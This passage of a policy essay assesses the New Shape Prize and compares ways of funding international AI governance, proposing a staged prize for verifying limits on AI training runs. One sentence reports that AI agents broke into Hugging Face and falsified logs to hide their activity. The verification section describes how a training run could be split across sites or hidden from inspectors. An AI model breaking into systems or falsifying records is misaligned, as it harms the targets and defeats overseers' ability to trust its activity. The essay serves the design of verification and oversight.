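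Portugal's law is the most concrete official result, and the hardest to credit to the competition. Magalhães, a Portuguese jurist, had been making the argument for about ten years before he entered, with support from lawyers and scientists in Portugal. The working group gave him money and international contacts three years before parliament voted. That may have helped, but he was already campaigning in Portugal and might have succeeded without it.

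Eight years is also a short time to judge plans for world institutions. If the Assembly calls a review conference and delegates work from the Second Charter, the prize will have contributed more than it has so far. The draft is at least available to them, which was the purpose of paying for plans before a crisis.

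## What a fixed sum could buy for the governance of AI

The shortlist of the New Shape Prize included a plan for dangers that the competition had not listed. One of the 17 proposals for UN reform was a World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and no other title on the shortlist mentions them. The summary in the Global Challenges Foundation's *World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks* (2018) describes the agency as either a new intergovernmental organisation or a UN body, with a mission to analyse, research, monitor and manage these risks and related technologies.

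The four tasks need very different powers. Anyone with a staff and a library can analyse and research risks. To monitor them, the agency would need access to laboratories and data centres, which their owners and governments would have to grant. To manage them, it would have to stop somebody from doing something, and would then face the same resistance as any other supranational body.

After the awards, others kept asking for parts of this agency. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, complained to Guterres in its *Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2021) that no central UN office identified and monitored long-term threats to human survival. The letter's first example was AI that grows beyond human control. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) took the view in *Existential risk and rapid technological change* that existential risks already fall within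 the Sendai Framework, the disaster agreement UN members adopted in 2015. On that reading, the UN has a mandate to study such risks but no power to inspect anyone.

### International AI governance in November 2026

The UN has since taken on the first two of the agency's tasks, but only for AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. New co-chairs are preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on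 International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they use the panel's findings to structure it.

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says the panel's main difficulty is that governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The shortlisted agency would have had a worse version of this problem, because if the same body assesses a technology and then restricts it, every government with a stake in the technology has a reason to influence the assessment.

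The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres called there for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The hosts had not planned to negotiate rules in Bridgetown, but governments' interest has grown quickly. Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* cites Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that 135 countries mentioned AI in the General Assembly in September, compared with close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

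The United States and China have cooperated more with each other on AI than either has with the UN. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

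Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At home he has preferred a voluntary accord, which AI executives signed at the White House in September. The Brussels Times describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

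Even the warning channel needs reporting rules and technical staff as well as a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports.

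None of these arrangements lets one government check what another country's AI developers are doing. A donor therefore has some well-defined gaps to work on, and far more methods to choose from than Szombatfalvy seems to have considered.

### What the New Shape Prize cost its entrants

A prize looks cheap to its sponsor partly because the losers work unpaid. The foundation paid 1.8 million dollars for 2,702 entries, or about 666 dollars each. Assuming each entry took 40 hours, the entrants together worked about 108,000 hours, roughly 60 years of full-time work, for an average of 17 dollars an hour. At 80 hours an entry, the average would be about 8 dollars.

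Three of the 2,702 entries won, so a typical entrant had about a 1 in 900 chance of winning $600,000. Someone who valued their time at $50 an hour and spent 40 hours on an entry would have put in $2,000 worth of time and needed a 1 in 300 chance to break even. The contest was therefore a reasonable gamble only for people who thought they were at least three times as likely to win as the average entrant, or who expected to enjoy the work or use it elsewhere.

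Most of that work is also unavailable to other people. The Global Challenges Foundation published 64 entries in its library, and the remaining 2,638 took more than 105,000 hours under the same assumption.

The time that losing entrants spend matters more for AI, because fewer people can do the work. An engineer who understands both AI chips and arms inspections probably has several well-paid job offers. A contest that asks a hundred such people for a finished design and rewards three takes the other 97 away from other useful work for a week or more. It may also fail to attract them at all, for the reason VoxEU gave about economists and the Wolfson Prize.

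### Other uses of similar money

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked nearly the same question as the foundation in its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*. It wanted designs for institutions that could keep the world stable after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Applicants had to explain whether their institution would work best if there were no AGI projects, one or several. That made the proposals easier to compare than the New Shape entries, which had no common scenario.

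The institute asked for research proposals instead of finished designs, and gave each selected researcher 15,000 dollars to write a paper. Applications closed on 1 April 2024 and the papers were due on 13 September. This call and a parallel one on AI and development drew 130 entrants and led to 16 grants worth 240,000 dollars in total (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Six of the grants, worth 90,000 dollars, went to designs for institutions, including a global agency to manage AGI projects, an international treaty against misaligned AGI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states run together.

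The institute could have financed 40 such papers for the price of one New Shape award. But the grants also had drawbacks. Reviewers considered each researcher's track record, and only non-profit organisations could receive the money, so an outsider like Harrison would have had little chance. The call mentioned the problem of persuading major states, but neither the grants nor the New Shape Prize included acceptability to governments among their selection criteria.

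OpenAI used grants to fund tests of procedures rather than descriptions of them. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of 100,000 dollars each for experiments in which members of the public would help decide how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The ten winners built and tested working prototypes within months, and in January 2024 OpenAI announced that it would form a team to develop the ideas. The program resembles the middle part of Zanganehpour's plan, with the advantage that OpenAI ran the AI systems and could act on the results. But it had no obligation to do so, and a procedure that suits one company may not suit an agreement between states.

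Other donors pay for people to talk to governments. Open Philanthropy's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change AI Governance Initiatives* describes a grant of $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and policy briefings on AI. That is slightly more than one New Shape award, and it paid for the continuing work of a team with access to ministers. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has supported unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts on military AI. Participants can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose. The value of these talks is hard to judge from outside, because they are private and officials seldom reveal where an idea came from. Minderoo's pledge to the Article 109 coalition is likewise meant to help win governments' consent.

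The MacArthur Foundation's 100&Change competition shows how a contest can pay for implementation. Its first round received 1,904 proposals, and in 2017 the foundation gave 100 million dollars to one of them, an early education programme for children displaced by the war in Syria. The winners, Sesame Workshop and the International Rescue Committee, could begin work at once because they needed no treaty and already had staff in the region. Researchers at New York University later tested a remote course from the programme and found that 11 weeks of it produced learning gains similar to those of a year of preschool, so the foundation could learn whether its money had worked. People who drafted a world constitution would have no comparable way to spend 100 million dollars.

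| Programme | What the money paid for | Amount in dollars | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Shape Prize, 2018 | Finished designs | 1.8 million | 2,702 | 3 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 (both calls) | Research papers | 240,000 | 130 | 16 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Experiments with prototypes | 1 million | Nearly 1,000 | 10 |
| Open Philanthropy, one grant | Papers, roundtables and briefings | 636,000 | Not a contest | 1 |
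| 100&Change, first round | Implementation | 100 million | 1,904 | 1 |

About one applicant in eight received a grant in the 2024 calls, compared with one New Shape entrant in 900. The grant rate was similar in 2015, when the institute chose 37 research teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to give them about 7 million dollars, according to *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015). The odds are not quite comparable, because grant winners still have to do the work and prize winners have already done it. But most of the unsuccessful grant applicants lost only the time they spent writing a proposal.

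Contests on AI have mostly been small or about something other than designing institutions. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute, another American non-profit, brought researchers together for two days to design institutions for transformative AI. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) divided $70,000 among the creators of educational works about superintelligence. In 2025 and 2026, no competition to design international AI institutions appears to have offered a sum comparable to the New Shape Prize's.

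### Which tasks suit a prize

Many designs for AI institutions already exist. *International AI Institutions* reviews and sorts existing proposals, from relying on current international law to adapting the institutions that states already have. Another open call would mostly produce more designs. A prize makes more sense where a practical tool is missing and anyone can see whether a new one works.

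Verification is the clearest case. Companies train the largest AI models by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the size of a training run can be measured in arithmetic operations. Suppose states agreed to limit each run to 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. An operator could cheat by dividing the run among ten sites with 10,000 chips each. If this caused no delay, the run would still take about 29 days, but each site would have performed only a tenth of the operations allowed.

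An inspector therefore has to find out how many chips exist, what they are doing and whether several sites are working on the same model. Power consumption gives some information, since a training run tends to use electricity more steadily than a service that answers users' questions. Records kept by the chips could give more. The company will not want the inspector to see the model or its data, so a good method must reveal little beyond what the inspector needs to know. The records must also be hard to falsify, and the AI itself might try. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

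Donors have begun to fund such tools with grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions a joint funding round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", secure devices that attach to AI chips and could enforce agreed rules or prove that the owner has followed them. Grants are the right way to start this work, because nobody will build a device without money for parts. Prize judges could then compare the results.

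Judges could use blind trials to test methods of detecting forbidden training runs. One team would run ordinary work on a cluster of chips and sometimes hide a forbidden run in it, and the entrants would have to say which runs broke the rules. A method that caught only 90 percent of forbidden runs would catch 29 in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so catching all 29 would be good evidence that a method's true rate is higher than 90 percent. False alarms matter as much as missed runs. If a country's data centres carried out 1,000 lawful jobs a day and the method wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce ten false accusations every day. To show with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 percent, a method would have to check 299 lawful jobs without flagging any.

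The threshold for the US–China warning channel is partly testable. Judges could give American and Chinese assessors a proposed definition of "serious" and the same hundred descriptions of incidents, then measure how often they agreed. More agreement would indicate a better definition, but the test would not show where the threshold ought to be, which is a political choice. Judges could check methods for evaluating new models similarly, by asking laboratories in several countries to test one model independently and compare their findings. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres asked in Bridgetown for "comparable assessments and common terminology", which both of these contests would help to produce.

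Treaty texts are harder to evaluate. The proposal *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would give political decisions to a council, scientific advice to a commission, monitoring to an agency and research to a joint laboratory, with a separate procedure for settling disputes. A jury could judge whether this or a rival draft has clearer duties or fewer loopholes, and former diplomats could look for weaknesses in a negotiation exercise. But nobody can test whether China would let the agency's inspectors in. Small grants to several teams that criticise each other's drafts would probably improve the texts as much as a large prize would, and waste less of the losers' time.

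The best text would also need a government to take it up. In a paper on treaties for emerging technologies, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2013) pointed out that only a UN member state can propose treaty text in the Economic and Social Council. It thought that even getting one of the council's subsidiary bodies to draft a treaty would take "massive political pressure".

No prize can buy a state's consent, because the money is trivial to a large government and a payment to its officials would be a bribe. A donor can at most pay for the talks, evidence and campaigns that might persuade a government.

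| Task | How to check the result | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a forbidden training run | Blind trials against people who try to hide one | Grants for early work, then a prize |
| Define a serious incident | Assessors in several countries classify the same cases | A small prize |
| Make safety tests comparable | Laboratories test the same model independently | A prize or a contract |
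| Draft a treaty | Expert criticism and negotiation exercises | Grants to several teams |
| Win the consent of states | Signature and ratification | Support for dialogue and campaigning |

### A prize of 5 million dollars for verification

Suppose a donor had 5 million dollars, the sum the foundation advertised in 2016, and wanted a way to verify compliance with a limit on AI training. The following plan is illustrative, and all its figures are open to argument.

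| Stage | Month | Payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Teams submit proposals of two pages | 1 | None |
| 16 teams build a prototype | 2 to 5 | 50,000 each, 800,000 in all |
| The best five improve it after a first test | 6 to 9 | 200,000 each, 1 million in all |
| Final blind trials | 10 | 1.5 million, shared by all methods that pass |
| Attackers try to hide forbidden runs | 6 to 10 | 400,000, according to how many they hide |
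| An outside body uses a method in a real inspection | Within three years | 800,000 |
| Computing and judges | Throughout | 500,000 |
| Total | | 5 million |

Because the first stage is short, losing teams spend little time on it. If 300 teams each spent four hours on a proposal, the total would be 1,200 hours, about 1 percent of the estimated total for New Shape entrants. Everyone who does substantial work afterwards receives some money for it. Staged payment is already familiar to grant-makers. The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a programme of up to 5 million dollars in which projects can last three years, but the institute at first commits only the first year's money and makes later payments depend on progress.

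Judges with imperfect information can easily miss the best entry in a large field, as the illustration about the New Shape jury showed. With 16 places, the organisers could allow for such mistakes by letting judges choose 12 teams and drawing the other four by lot from all proposals that met the basic rules. An unusual idea would then have some chance of reaching the trials even if a judge disliked it, and the trials would soon reveal any bad ideas.

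Attackers need their own reward because the organisers cannot think of every way to cheat. The attackers should be strangers to the entrants, who should not know in advance how many of the runs break the rules.

The payment for use is conditional, like Bok's second instalment, but its condition is much easier to meet than winning a Senate vote. Use by a government, an international body or a company that opened its data centre to an outside inspector would count. The donor should also publish at the start how any leftover money will be used, for instance to finance another round of trials. Doubts like those about the foundation's unpaid prize money would make governments less likely to trust the inspection method.

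The cost of computing limits how realistic the trials can be. At an assumed 3 dollars an hour for each chip, half a million dollars rents 1,000 chips for just under seven days, leaving nothing to pay the judges. Ten groups of 100 chips could run the 328 trials in that time, at about five hours each, provided that all the methods could observe the same runs. A real training run may use a thousand times as many chips as one trial, for a hundred times as long. The donor would need to borrow a larger cluster from a data-centre owner or accept that the trials would show only whether a method works in principle.

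### What could defeat it

The most obvious danger is that entries will be out of date by the time the winners are announced. A contest on the New Shape Prize's 18-month calendar that opened in late May 2025 would have closed to entries in March 2026, the month the UN panel first met, and announced its winners in the last week of November. Entrants could not have taken account of the panel's report, the attack on Hugging Face or the agreement between Trump and Xi. Ten months to the final trials is better, but still a long time in this field.

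The limit may become obsolete. If developers learn to produce equally dangerous systems with much smaller training runs, a method that detects only large runs will pass every trial without protecting anyone. The organisers could revise the test between stages, but teams that had built devices for the old one could fairly complain. A fair compromise would be to announce in advance when the test can change and to pay teams for the extra work.

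American export controls could exclude the people whose trust matters most. Global Times reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, so a Chinese team might be unable to use a test cluster containing them. If only Americans and their allies built and attacked the winning method, China could reasonably suspect a hidden means of spying on its data centres. The donor could hold trials in a third country with older chips that both sides may use, though the test would be less realistic. Even then, a national intelligence service would have much more money for cheating than the 400,000 dollars in the attackers' fund.

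Publication also creates a risk, because an account of how attackers hid a forbidden run would show others how to do the same. The organisers would have to withhold some details, at least until the entrants had repaired the weakness, which would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

There may also be no agreed limit to verify. The Shenzhen summit brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and both governments still want to lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said in a discussion reported by VOA that the September summit may have achieved close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to win the race, or to catch up, has reason to refuse a limit even if it were certain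 the other side would comply. Reliable inspection would help only governments that would accept a limit if they could trust the other side to keep it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said it is one of them.
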